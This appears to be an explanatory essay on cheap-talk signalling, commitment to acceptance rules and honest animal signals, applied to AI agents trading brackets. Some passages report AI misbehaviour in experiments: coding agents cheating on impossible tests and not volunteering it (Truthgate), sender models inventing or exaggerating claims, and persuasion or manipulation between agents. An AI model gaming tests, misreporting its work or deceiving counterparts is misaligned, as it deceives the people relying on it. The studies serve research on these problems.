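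The bias also determines where the cut goes. Suppose the two companies define HIGH as any strength above 0.5, with *b* = 0.1 and no penalty for misuse. A buyer that trusts the definition gives ratings of 0.25 and 0.75. The supplier then gains by sending HIGH for every batch above 0.4, since its ideal rating for those batches is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25. Once the buyer works this out, it lowers its ratings to 0.2 and 0.7, and the supplier's best cut drops to 0.35. The cut keeps moving towards 0.3, so HIGH comes to mean a strength above about 0.3, even though the written definition still sets the cut at 0.5.

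### Why fewer words do not create trust

The coarseness comes from the conflict of interest, so this result is not an argument for small vocabularies. If *b* is 0.1, the supplier's agent can credibly report only two ranges even if it can use any sentence in English, because every sentence will effectively mean LOW or HIGH. If *b* is 0.3, no message is credible, even if the agent can say only PASS or FAIL. If *b* is 0.01, seven ranges are possible, so restricting the agents to two words raises the buyer's error from 0.003 to 0.021. A fully rational receiver knows the sender's bias and draws the correct inference from each message, so a smaller vocabulary does not make it trust any message more and may leave it with less information.

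Changing how messages travel can move the limit. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) showed that randomly replacing a small share of messages in transit can make both sides better off at almost every level of bias. They trace the idea to Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two states. If it arrives, the receiver knows the state. If it doesn't, the receiver can't tell whether the bird got lost or was never sent. In Myerson's game, that doubt makes communication possible where reliable messages would have failed. They also describe a result by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan that several rounds of two-way talk can help both sides compared with a single message. Two rational agents may therefore do worse if they limit themselves to one word sent in one direction.

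Biologists have found a similar pattern in a model of animal fights. Fighting animals often have only a few distinct displays, although what they signal, such as how much they value the food at stake, probably varies continuously. Enquist, Ghirlanda and Hurd (1998), in *Discrete conventional signalling of a continuous variable*, modelled fights in which animals can signal that value by convention. They looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, which no rare alternative can displace once most of the population uses them. The stable strategies used a few displays, each covering a range of values. Neither perfect signalling nor silence was stable.

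The two animals can communicate to some extent because both want to avoid injury, but their conflict over the food limits how much. Enquist and colleagues therefore predict more precise signals in fights over small resources. By analogy, agents might sustain more precise messages about a box of screws than about a year's supply of steel. Even for animals, though, the data needed to test the model thoroughly were lacking.

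A small set of signals does not prove that the agents' interests conflict, however. Grafen and Johnstone found, in tentative numerical results in *Why we need ESS signalling theory*, that errors in perception can also make signals fall into distinct types. Two agents with identical interests have good reason to choose a short list of messages so that each is received clearly, but clear reception doesn't affect whether either agent should believe the other.

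### Receivers that words can mislead

All of this assumes a receiver that makes no mistakes. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) notes that economists call a receiver credulous if it trusts messages too much despite knowing the sender's incentives, and discusses whether language models share such human biases. A fixed vocabulary might protect a credulous receiver, but Crawford and Sobel's proof cannot establish that, so it would have to be tested in experiments with actual receivers.

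A short vocabulary doesn't always help a credulous receiver, such as a buyer's agent that takes every message at its written meaning. With *b* = 0.1 and exact reports, the supplier overstates each batch by 0.1, or claims the maximum of 1, and the buyer's mean squared error is about 0.009. If the convention instead allows only LOW and HIGH, with the written cut at 0.5, the error rises to 0.026. The short vocabulary helps only when the conflict is large. With *b* = 0.5, it reduces the error from 0.167 to 0.146, because the supplier can no longer push the rating above 0.75. Even then, the buyer would do better to ignore the supplier, which would give an error of 0.083.

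The stronger case for a short vocabulary is that it limits forms of persuasion this model leaves out. In Buyl and colleagues' experiment, irrelevant friendly talk made the same argument more persuasive, and a sender limited to two words cannot add such talk. Longer exchanges were also more persuasive in Cheng and You's *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), in which several models tried to move a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, along a seven-point scale from strongly opposing a claim to strongly supporting it. DeepSeek-R1 moved it by an average of 0.23 points in a single round and 1.27 over several, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet moved it by 0.14 and 1.04.

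An argument may give the receiver good reasons to change its mind. When 45 people reviewed some of the transcripts, they judged most of the small model's changes reasonable in direction and size. Cheng and You did not test sending the same facts in a fixed code, so their results show how much several rounds of free text can change a receiver's view, but not how much better it would decide without the free text.

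Results from experiments on senders are further from the theory. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight AI models in the sender's position in Crawford and Sobel's game, with biases from 0 to 0.12. The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias, rather than a range. When the bias was 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. On a scale from 0 (messages reveal nothing) to 1 (messages reveal everything), the average score at a bias of 0.12 was 0.82, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. (These averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its calls.) Human subjects in laboratory versions of the game also often reveal more than they would in equilibrium, though the models' gap on this measure was very large.

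The receiver in this experiment was a statistical program fitted to the messages. It learned to subtract the constant exaggeration, so the models gained nothing by exaggerating. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff barely changed how much they revealed.

This may not last if developers train agents for profit. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models did so in at most 0.5%. The reasoning models could evidently play the game strategically, but only did so when prompted. A buyer that expects a supplier's agent to keep adding exactly *b* is relying on a habit, since the agent could do better by adding more.

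The same experiment also supports fixed formats. With a bias of 0.01 and the hint about the number of ranges, GPT-5.5 stated the correct seven-range division in 80% of its messages. But it variously gave the number of the range, its endpoints or a single value. The first decoding program put all of these on one scale and scored the messages at 0.17. A corrected program scored them at 0.54, close to the theoretical 0.53. The messages had been informative throughout, and a written format would have prevented the misreading without reducing the number of messages.

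### Messages that everyone ignores

The game also has an equilibrium in which messages mean nothing, however small the bias. The supplier's agent sends the same word for every batch, or picks words at random, and the buyer's agent rates every batch 0.5 whatever the message. Neither gains by changing alone, because the buyer's agent would ignore a truthful message and the supplier's messages contain no information for the buyer's agent to use. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium. Crawford and Sobel's model has other equilibria unless *b* is at least 1/4, though *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* summarizes classical theory as predicting only babbling when incentives diverge.

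Babbling can occur even when players share interests. In a game from Columbia University lecture slides, players announce "Yes" or "No" before deciding whether to join a hunt that needs everyone. It is an equilibrium for players to announce honestly and believe each other, but it is also an equilibrium for them to ignore the announcements. Publishing a vocabulary therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will act on messages that use it.

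There are reasons to expect a more informative equilibrium. Both sides do best, on average, in the equilibrium with the most ranges, so both have a reason to aim for it. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2004) adds a second kind of message that carries a small penalty for falsifying it. As that penalty shrinks towards zero, the most informative equilibrium survives, and babbling survives only if it is the only equilibrium. Blume and colleagues describe a similar result by Ying Chen, in which a small share of always-honest senders and naive receivers leads to an equilibrium close to the most informative one. If many AI agents report as openly as the models in Hasani Balyani and colleagues' experiment, they could have the same effect even in a market where other agents are strategic.

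### What changes when the agents meet again

A sender that communicates repeatedly can learn which messages work best. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) studied a sender that uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The sender keeps a running estimate of how well each message has worked in each state. It usually sends the one with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random. The receiver always knows how the sender currently chooses messages and responds in its own best interest.

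When the two sides' preferences differed, no pattern of messages was stable, not even Crawford and Sobel's ranges. In simulations, the sender used one message for all states above a threshold. Below it, the sender revealed nearly everything, but kept switching each state to the message previously used for the state above, so the meanings never stopped shifting. Both sides still did better than in the best equilibrium of the one-shot game, but this depends on the receiver keeping up with every change. An arbitrator reading one of these messages a year later would need to know what it meant on the day it was sent, so the language is informative but not pass/fail legible.

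Repetition also lets the receiver respond to lies. Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, in *Honest signalling made simple*, note that punishment can consist of ignoring a cheat's future signals. In Crawford and Sobel's model, this means switching to babbling. Suppose the buyer learns the true strength after each deal, and stops listening for good after one false report. By exaggerating once, the supplier gains at most *b*². In every later deal it loses an extra 1/12, because its messages no longer carry information. If another deal always follows with probability *δ*, exact honesty pays when

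*b*² ≤ *δ* / [12(1 − *δ*)].

With *b* = 0.1, an 11% chance of another deal is enough to make exact reports credible. At *b* = 0.25, where no message is credible in a single deal, a 43% chance is enough. By this calculation, a regular supplier could credibly report a precise strength score even when a stranger could not credibly send PASS.

The buyer must be able to check the strength afterwards and recognise the same supplier next time, which requires a credential. It must also carry out its threat to ignore a supplier that lies. Doing so raises the buyer's error from zero to 0.083 in every later deal, so the buyer has a good reason to forgive the lie, and a supplier that expects forgiveness has much less reason to be honest.

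## Why a receiver can gain from a fixed acceptance rule

A buyer that waits until it catches a lie to decide how to respond will tend to forgive, and suppliers can plan on that. The buyer can avoid this by committing, which in game theory means binding oneself to a response before the other side moves and letting the other side know. Publishing an acceptance rule is one way to commit. It changes what suppliers send, because a supplier that knows the rule gains nothing from a message that has no effect under it.

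*Information Bargaining* (2025) describes a receiver that announces it will ignore the sender unless the sender adopts a way of signalling that leaves the receiver at least as well off as the sender. The sender then has to reveal more to be heard. A fixed rule can also help the receiver when the sender has real evidence but the receiver has time to look at only a little of it.

### Five facts and two proofs

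Glazer and Rubinstein's *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (2006) analyses a claim that depends on five facts. Each fact is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the others, and the claim is true if at least three are yes. The speaker knows all five and wants the listener to accept the claim whether or not it is true. The speaker can prove any fact that is yes, but can present only two proofs. In the bracket trade, the facts might be the results of five lab tests, and the buyer's agent might open only two certificates per batch.

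The five facts can combine in 2⁵ = 32 equally likely ways, and the claim is true in 16 of them. A listener that accepted everything, or nothing, would be wrong in 16 cases.

The obvious rule is to accept any claim backed by two proofs. Every speaker with a true claim can supply them, but so can a speaker with exactly two yeses, whose claim is false. There are 10 ways to choose two facts from five, so this rule errs in 10 cases.

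A better rule divides the facts into two groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and accepts two proofs only if they come from the same group. If at least three facts are yes, two of them must share a group, so every true claim still succeeds. The rule makes four errors, accepting a false claim when the speaker's two yeses are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. Glazer and Rubinstein also try a rule that requires neighbouring facts, such as 2 and 3, and it does almost as well.

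| Rule | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Errors in 32 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two proofs | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Two neighbouring facts | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Two facts from the same group | 4 | 0 | 4 |

No rule makes fewer than four errors. Take a case with exactly three yeses, such as 1, 2 and 4. Any proof the speaker can give there is also open to a speaker with only two of those three yeses. The listener must therefore either reject the true claim or accept at least one of three false ones. The same holds for all 10 cases with three yeses, and each case with two yeses overlaps with three of them. If the listener makes *T* errors in cases with three yeses and *P* errors in cases with two, then

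*T* + 3*P* ≥ 10.

With three errors, the left side is at most 9, so the listener must make at least four. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that accepting some proofs only with some probability would not help either.

The grouping in the best rule is arbitrary. Nothing about fact 3 ties it to facts 1 and 2, and the other nine ways of splitting five facts into a group of three and a group of two work just as well. But the speaker has to know which split the listener uses. If speakers don't know and offer two of their yeses at random, the two facts share a group only 40% of the time. The listener would then, on average, reject 9.6 of the 16 true claims and accept 4 of the 10 false claims that have two yeses, for a total of 13.6 errors, more than under the obvious rule.

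Glazer and Rubinstein note that some ways of splitting facts into groups seem natural. If the facts concern Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, people may group them by gender. Agents from two different companies can't count on finding the same split natural, so they need to write it down. They may well disagree about who writes it, since each supplier would like a group made up of its own strong points.

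Any speaker with three yeses can find two in the same group, so a speaker that knows the rule but offers facts 1 and 4 is almost certainly making a false claim. The listener is right to reject that pair, even though the same two proofs would count in the speaker's favour without the rule.

### Giving a manipulable score less weight

Many decisions depend on a score rather than on a few yes/no facts. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study how much weight a receiver should give to a score that senders can inflate. Suppose each supplier has a natural score *η*, which it would report if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability *γ*, such as skill at picking flattering samples. The buyer rates the supplier at *β* times the reported score. The more weight *β* the buyer gives the score, the more suppliers inflate it, so the reported score is

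*x* = *η* + *βγ*.

The buyer wants its rating to match *η*. In the simplest case, *η* and *γ* are unrelated, and each has an average of zero and a variance of 1. The buyer's error is then *βx* − *η* = −(1 − *β*)*η* + *β*²*γ*, and its mean squared error is

(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴.

The first term is the loss from underusing the score, and the second is the loss from rewarding people who game it.

| Weight *β* | How the buyer arrives at it | Mean squared error |
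|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores the score | 1.00 |
| 1 | Assumes that nobody games the score | 1.00 |
| 0.68 | Keeps refitting the weight to new data until it stops changing | 0.32 |
| 0.59 | Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.29 |

A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the data the buyer receives, so a slightly lower weight reduces accuracy on those data very little. It also gives suppliers less reason to inflate their scores. For small reductions, the gain from less inflation is larger than the loss of accuracy, so the buyer benefits from lowering the weight, down to 0.59.

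Suppliers that expect the buyer to use a weight of 0.59 send more honest scores, and the best weight for those scores is 0.74. A buyer that switches to 0.74 without warning reduces its error to 0.26. But if suppliers come to expect 0.74, they inflate their scores more and the error rises to 0.37.

The result depends on suppliers differing in their ability to game the score. If all of them inflated equally, the buyer could subtract the inflation. The advice reverses if the buyer wants to know about gaming ability itself, perhaps because it is hiring an agent to negotiate on its behalf. In this numerical case, the best weight is above the refitted weight once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of what the buyer wants to match.

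Suppliers won't change their reports to suit one customer in a thousand, so a small buyer does best to use whatever weight fits the current data. The same is true of every other small buyer. Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention or collusion could move such a market towards the better weight. A convention shared by many buyers might do the same. In slides with the same title, Frankel and Kartik (2020) say that more complicated rules can typically do better than a single fixed weight, but simple ones are easier to verify and commit to.

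Frankel and Kartik's result only partly supports a rule that ignores free text. It implies that a receiver should rely less on whatever is easiest to manipulate, which for a buyer's agent probably means the supplier's prose more than its test records. But the best weight in their model is always above zero, and approaches zero only as manipulation becomes extremely easy. An agent that acts on PASS alone gives the prose no weight, so its rule needs a further justification, such as Buyl and colleagues' finding that irrelevant friendly talk sways AI models.

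### When a good argument arrives

The rule with two groups creates no such temptation. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when there are finitely many cases and the listener can only accept or reject, the speaker always has a best reply that leaves the listener willing to follow its own best rule after hearing the proofs. They also show that this can fail when the listener has three options.

Their example can be restated for a buyer of brackets. Suppose 40% of batches are perfect and 60% have a flawed finish. A supplier can prove that a batch is flawed but not that it is perfect. The buyer can pay full price, pay a reduced price or send the batch back. Suppliers prefer full price to a reduced price, and a reduced price to a return. The buyer gains 1 for paying the right price for the batch, loses 1 for paying the wrong one, and gets 0 for sending it back.

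The buyer's best rule is to pay the reduced price when a supplier proves a flaw and to return every other batch. Suppliers with flawed batches then prove the flaw, and the buyer averages 0.6. Under this rule, any supplier that offers no proof must have a perfect batch. That supplier could correctly argue that the rule itself shows its batch is perfect, and both sides would gain from that sale if the buyer paid full price. But if suppliers expect the buyer to accept this argument, those with flawed batches will withhold the proof and make the same argument. A buyer that can't commit to the rule averages only 0.2.

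So a receiver may have to refuse an argument that is both honest and correct. Whether an AI agent will do so depends heavily on the agent. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations*, Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues (2026) ran 1,049 games in which one agent held $100 and another tried to raise money from it for a cause. The holder was told to keep as much as possible, but to give if it judged that reasonable. The choice of holder explained 47% of the variation in the amount given, and the choice of asker explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

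None of the holders had a fixed rule, but those that refused the opening request in at least three quarters of their games gave away less than 13% of the money overall. When a holder's first gift was $5 or less, it went on to give everything in 4% of games, compared with 95% when the first gift exceeded $50. Making one exception may have led holders to make more, or those that made a large first gift may have been going to give generously anyway.

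Training changed this behaviour. Sadab and colleagues trained a small model to imitate two holders that never lost, and its losses fell from 95% of the money to 1%. They also trained a different model on dialogues in which the assistant persuades people and almost never refuses a request, and the share it gave away as a holder rose from 12% to 84%. A company that trains an agent to sell may therefore make it worse at buying.

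Written requirements can help an agent ignore pressure. In one case from *Loyal Agents* (2026), a user set four limits for a renters' insurance policy, including a premium of at most $45 a month, and the policy offered met all of them. Three manipulative messages used a cashback offer, a scare and an invented discount to urge the agent to ask for needless checks. The agent, a small model called Marin-8B-Instruct, compared the policy with the four limits and chose to buy it. This is a single success, so it does not show how often the approach works.

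The requirements must also be enough to determine the decision. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines AI judges that apply written criteria with no rule for resolving conflicts between them. The judge has to choose the trade-off itself, and better reasoning cannot recover a rule that nobody wrote. One strict alternative is to name a winner only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and to defer the decision when criteria conflict.

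The firmest commitment keeps the decision away from the model that reads the arguments, as the outside safeguard in *Who Should Know What?* did.

### AI receivers without a fixed rule

MixTalk, the game in *Verification Required*, gives some idea of how well AI receivers do when they judge each message as it comes. The sender plays a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or someone selling a used car. It knows 12 attributes in the small version and 24 in the large one, each scored from 0 to 4. It chooses which attributes to make claims about, with a deduction from its payoff for each claim, and adds a short free-text statement. Half the attributes are checkable, and the receiver can make two to four checks in the small version and three to eight in the large one, also with a deduction from its payoff. It then estimates every attribute.

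The sender gains when the receiver's estimate is accurate for some attributes and when it is high for others. If a fully reliable check contradicts any of the sender's claims, the sender loses everything it would have gained from persuasion in that game.

Five AI models played every pairing in both roles, with 90 games per pairing in each version. The researchers concluded that skill at sending and skill at receiving were largely opposed. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked second as a sender and fourth as a receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash ranked fourth as a sender and first as a receiver. GPT-4.1 mini was an exception, coming last in both roles. Five models are too few for the pattern to be more than suggestive, but it is consistent with Sadab and colleagues' result on training for persuasion.

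The receivers were about equally accurate. In the small version, their accuracy scores ranged only from 0.83 to 0.86, and their payoffs differed mostly because they spent different amounts on checks. GPT-4.1 mini spent so much that its average payoff was negative.

The researchers also varied what one receiver, GPT-5 mini, could check. When it could check nothing, it was least accurate, and the sender, Grok 4.1 Fast, invented and exaggerated far more. When it automatically saw the truth about every attribute the sender mentioned, it was most accurate, and Grok mostly stopped inventing and left out unfavourable attributes instead. A receiver can handle omissions with an acceptance rule that treats a missing item as a failure, much as the buyer's agent holds payment on any message other than PASS.

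Finally, the researchers tried to improve Grok as a receiver without retraining it. They took the highest-earning receiver from each game and calculated how often these winners checked each claimed attribute and how many checks they made in total. They added these figures to Grok's instructions, along with a cap on checks 25% above the winners' average.

The method's effect was measured by regret, which is how far a receiver's payoff falls short of the best receiver's payoff in the same games, against whichever sender causes the largest shortfall. Grok's regret fell by 5.1% in the small version and by 23.6% in the large one, where it went from 0.23 to about 0.18 on a payoff scale from −1 to 1. Most of the gain came from lower checking costs, which fell by as much as 18.7% with no loss of accuracy, and there is little sign that the method made Grok harder to fool.

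MixTalk tested the new checking policy on only one receiver and reused messages that the senders had written before the change. The senders therefore could not become more honest in response to the policy or find a way around it. Commitment is supposed to change how senders behave, and MixTalk does not test whether it does.

### Gaming a known rule

A published rule helps cheats, because a supplier whose batch passed only tests 4 and 5 knows exactly which two certificates to send. Glazer and Rubinstein's count includes this problem, since their four errors are the cases in which such a supplier succeeds. But they assume that the facts are settled before the speaker acts. If suppliers can choose which tests to prepare for, they may work on tests 4 and 5 and neglect the rest, and the two certificates will then be weak evidence about the whole batch.

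Keeping the rule secret doesn't necessarily solve this. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, point out that people try to learn hidden rules, such as those behind credit scores, and game them too. They define the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error a decision-maker incurs by hiding its rule, and give a condition under which it is positive, so publishing the rule is better.

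Secrecy helps in some settings. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, consider a worker who has two tasks and alone knows which is easier. If the worker doesn't know which task will earn the larger reward, neglecting the harder one is riskier. But secrecy also exposes a cautious worker to more risk. Suppliers facing a secret acceptance rule would presumably want a higher price for the same reason.

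A receiver can also publish what it cares about but not what it will check. Lazear (2004) argues in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* that this can backfire when checks are rare. Suppose a supplier can cheat on ten items, gains $100 from each, and pays $300 for each cheat the buyer finds. If the buyer checks two items at random, the expected penalty per item is $60, so the supplier cheats on all ten. If the buyer announces which two it will check, the supplier is at least honest about those. With a penalty of $600, the expected penalty under random checking is $120, so the supplier is honest about all ten. Keeping the checked items secret therefore helps only if checks are frequent enough, or penalties large enough, to deter cheating.

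Random checks can help even without a penalty. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) shows this with three yes/no facts, where a claim is true if at least two are yes and the listener can check only one. Without randomness, the best rule is to accept if the speaker can show that fact 1 or fact 2 is yes. This rule errs in two of the eight possible cases, when fact 1 or fact 2 is the only yes. The listener does better by asking the speaker to name two yeses and checking one of them at random. True claims always pass, but a speaker with only one yes must also name a false one and gets caught half the time, so the three such cases produce 1.5 errors on average.

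Randomizing the decision to accept a claim doesn't always help the listener. If two scores each range from 1 to 5 and the claim is that they add up to at least 7, the listener's best rule is to accept only if shown a 5. That rule is wrong for 5 of the 25 possible pairs of scores.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents respond to deterrence. *Truthgate* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with visible tests that no correct solution could pass, so any pass was a cheat, and used hidden checks that the agents could not reach. Four one-sentence notices meant to deter cheating each reduced cheating by Claude Sonnet, one of the models tested, by 64% to 95%, with no measurable drop in honest passes. Agents that cheated almost never volunteered this, but they always admitted it when asked. A convention could use this by making the question part of the required message.

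Nobody outside the buyer's company can apply a secret rule, so a message judged by one is not pass/fail legible, and a supplier cannot tell a fair rejection from an arbitrary one. The same problem arises if the buyer quietly changes its threshold as false messages become more common. A random check, by contrast, can remain legible if the buyer publishes the procedure in advance and records which item it drew, because an arbitrator can then repeat the decision. But two suppliers with identical batches can still get different verdicts, and the one that is rejected will need convincing that the draw was fair.

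## Cheap signals that stay honest among animals

Some animals settle disputes without published acceptance rules or arbitrators. They use conventional signals, such as a patch of dark feathers, that require almost no resources to produce and look easy to fake. Biologists have argued since the 1970s about what keeps such signals honest. In principle, a signal of this kind can stay reliable if the two animals want the same outcome, if they deal with each other repeatedly, or if lying harms a cheat more than it helps.

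Honest signals are easy to explain when the sender and receiver share the same interests. *Communication and Common Interest* points out that there is no mystery about why cells respond to hormones from other cells in the same body. Separate animals rarely share interests so completely, but partial agreement can be enough, as when two rivals for food both want to avoid injury. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, suggests that this partial agreement may be why the cheapest signals seem to occur mostly in aggressive encounters, where the conflict looks sharpest.

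Repeated dealings help even when a signal is easy to misuse. Siberian jays give a warning call when they see a perched predator. Neighbours intruding on a territory sometimes give the same call with no predator present, to get at the owners' food. Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, played recorded warning calls to breeding jays in the wild. The breeders fled sooner and returned later after calls from former members of their group than after calls from neighbours or strangers.

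A good record is useful only if the quality it concerns is stable. In *The corruption of honest signalling* (1991), Marian Stamp Dawkins and Guilford write that hens fight and display when they first meet and then remember who won, so a settled pecking order needs no costly displays. Red deer stags can't rely on memory like this. A stag that guards a group of females has little time to eat and may lose weight throughout the mating season, so the result of one contest is a poor guide to a contest a week later.

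### What a bluff has to cost

Animals that compete for food as strangers don't know each other's past behaviour, so honesty between them depends on what happens to a cheat. The biologist Magnus Enquist modelled this problem in 1985. In a simplified contest like his, each animal is either strong or weak, and knows its own strength but not its rival's. Before they compete for food worth *V*, each signals STRONG or WEAK, which takes no effort.

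An animal that signals WEAK gives way to one that signals STRONG. When both signal WEAK, each gets the food half the time, so a weak animal averages *V*/2 against other weak ones. When both signal STRONG, they fight.

If a weak animal bluffs, other weak animals give way and it wins *V* instead of *V*/2. But a strong animal does not give way. It attacks, and the bluffer suffers damage *D*, when an honest signal would have let it leave with nothing lost. If strong animals make up a share *p* of the population, honesty pays as long as

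*pD* ≥ (1 − *p*)*V*/2.

With *V* = 10 and *p* = 0.2, the right-hand side is 4, so *D* must be at least 20, twice the value of the food. If only one animal in twenty is strong, *D* must be at least 95, because a bluffer rarely meets an opponent that can hurt it.

An honest weak animal never incurs *D*, and sending either signal does not in itself lower an animal's payoff. The animals could swap the two signals' meanings without changing any payoff.

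The condition assumes that strong animals always attack a rival that signals STRONG. If they attack only half the time, *D* has to be at least 40, and even higher if an unchallenged bluffer gets some of the food.

### The cost of lying and the cost of signalling

For years the leading explanation of honest signals was the handicap principle, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975. On this view, a peacock's tail is a reliable sign of quality because it is wasteful, and only a high-quality peacock can bear the waste. Alan Grafen published a mathematical model in 1990 that most biologists took as confirmation.

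In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) argued that honesty depends on how much a false signal would harm the animal sending it, and that a true signal can be harmless. In their simplest example, an animal of quality *q* sends a signal *s*. The signal does no harm if *s* is at or below *q*, and kills the animal if *s* is above *q*. Every animal gains from appearing better than it is, so each sends the highest signal it can survive, which equals its true quality and does it no harm.

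Real costs don't jump from zero to death like that, so Lachmann and colleagues proved that smooth costs can also work if they rise steeply enough just above the honest signal. They constructed such costs for a courtship game like Grafen's and for Charles Godfray's well-known model of begging chicks. On the models' own scales, the cost to honest signallers stayed below 0.01 in the courtship game and below 0.001 in the begging model, and could be made even smaller.

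In nature, a signal may do as much harm to honest signallers as to dishonest ones. If a chick's begging attracts predators, for example, the danger may be the same whether or not the chick is hungry. Honest begging then has to be harmful too, as Godfray assumed.

Lachmann and colleagues argue that whether animals need a costly signal, such as a peacock's tail, depends on whether the receiver can check a cheap one. A peahen that chooses a mate for his genes learns how good they are only much later, from the survival of her chicks, and by then she can't punish the male. A sparrow that doubts a rival's badge can test it by approaching the rival or starting a fight. Lachmann and colleagues therefore predict cheap conventional signals where interests coincide or where receivers can verify the claim, and costly signals elsewhere. Among people, they expect costly signals in one-time dealings, for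 claims that nobody can verify, and when a liar gains more than any punishment would take away.

When receivers punish false signals, they can match the punishment to the meaning of a whole message. Lachmann and colleagues illustrate this with a six-word language for asking a relative for food: "goat", "rabbit", "apple", "one", "two" and "three". Suppose that each word carried a fixed penalty, whether or not the request was honest. A penalty for "two" large enough to stop a man who needs one goat from asking for two would also deter honest requests for two apples. A relative who punishes only false requests can punish a lie about goats more than a lie about apples. Similarly, a buyer can set a higher penalty for a false PASS on brackets for a hospital ceiling than on brackets for a garden shed, though the word is the same.

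Punishment can also fall on exaggeration but not on understatement. If a car does 20 miles to the gallon, a buyer who was told 30 will be angry later, but few buyers would retaliate if the dealer had said 10, even though that is just as false.

However, steep penalties make misunderstandings more harmful. Suppose strong animals in the contest above mistake an honest weak animal for a bluffer in 5% of their meetings with it. With *D* = 20, the honest animal loses an average of 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.2 per contest, out of the 4 it would otherwise win. Lachmann and colleagues expect selection to favour precise signals for this reason. Their reasoning supports using legible pass/fail messages wherever a false message carries a heavy penalty.

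### The dispute over handicaps

One of the three, Szabolcs Számadó, has since gone further. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) argue that biologists should reject the handicap principle altogether. They attribute honesty to trade-offs that differ between good and poor signallers, and hold that a handicap to the honest signaller is neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

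They make the case with Grafen's own model. A male's fitness there is

*w* = *p*ʳ*q*ᵃ,

where *p*ʳ is his success in mating and *q*ᵃ is his chance of survival. Each extra unit of advertising, *a*, multiplies that chance by his quality *q*, a number below 1. Suppose that one more unit would raise mating success by half. A male with *q* = 0.8 gains from it, since 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. A male with *q* = 0.5 loses, since 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The poor male stays modest because exaggeration would cost him more than it brought in, and nothing in the calculation requires waste.

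Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace how the idea nevertheless became the standard explanation. They put much of the blame on Grafen, who they think confused "these honest signals are costly" with "these signals are honest because they are costly" when interpreting the model.

*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* tested the rival accounts directly in an experiment with human participants. Számadó and colleagues report that people signalled honestly in every treatment where the trade-off favoured high-quality senders, whether the honest signal cost them something, cost nothing or brought them a gain. Critics of the handicap principle ran this experiment, so a replication by the principle's defenders would be stronger evidence than another by its critics.

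*The evolution of index signals to avoid the cost of dishonesty*, by Biernaskie, Grafen and Perry, argues that costly signalling theory still gives the ultimate reason for honesty, because the cost of dishonesty can lead animals to evolve signals they physically can't fake. But Biernaskie's definition of the theory includes costs that only a liar would bear, so Lachmann and colleagues' cost-free signals fit it too.

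Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "costly". Hurd suggests that, past a certain point, asking how closely a model matches real signals is more useful than asking whether it describes a handicap. Neither side thinks a signal stays reliable under conflict if cheats benefit from it. They still disagree about Zahavi's stronger claim that waste itself makes a signal credible. If that were true, there would be little reason to believe a one-word message between agents.

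### Wasps with painted faces

Some of the best evidence that animals punish a bluff comes from *Polistes dominula*, a paper wasp with black marks on its yellow face. In 2004 Elizabeth Tibbetts and James Dale reported that queens whose marks were more "broken" tended to be larger and higher-ranking. Brokenness combines the number of spots with the waviness of their edges, according to Science News' *Paper wasps object to dishonest face spots*. Tibbetts painted some wasps' faces with model-aeroplane paint. Wasps whose new marks exaggerated their strength suffered more intense aggression when they lost a fight, while paint that left the natural pattern unchanged did not make fights worse.

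Tibbetts and Izzo (2010), in *Social Punishment of Dishonest Signalers Caused by Mismatch between Signal and Behavior*, tested whether wasps detect a rival's false face by comparing it with the way she fights. They set up 81 contests between queens that had never met, each pair matched to within 0.005 grams. One wasp in each pair received paint that either gave her the face of a top-quarter fighter or left her appearance unchanged. She also received either methoprene, a hormone substitute that makes queens behave more dominantly, or just the solvent. Each of the four combinations had about 20 pairs. The researchers filmed each pair for two hours, and an observer who did not know the treatments counted mounts, bites and grapples.

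Wasps with a stronger face and ordinary behaviour received more aggression than any other group (*p* = 0.015 compared with the untreated-looking controls). Wasps with both a stronger face and stronger behaviour received no more aggression than the controls, so rivals were reacting to the mismatch between a stronger face and ordinary behaviour, not to the stronger face alone.

The effect was moderate. The published test statistic implies that the treatments explained about 13% of the variation in aggression, measured on a logarithmic scale. The most important comparison for the mismatch explanation is between a stronger face alone and a stronger face with matching behaviour. It used about 40 pairs and gave a *p*-value of 0.035.

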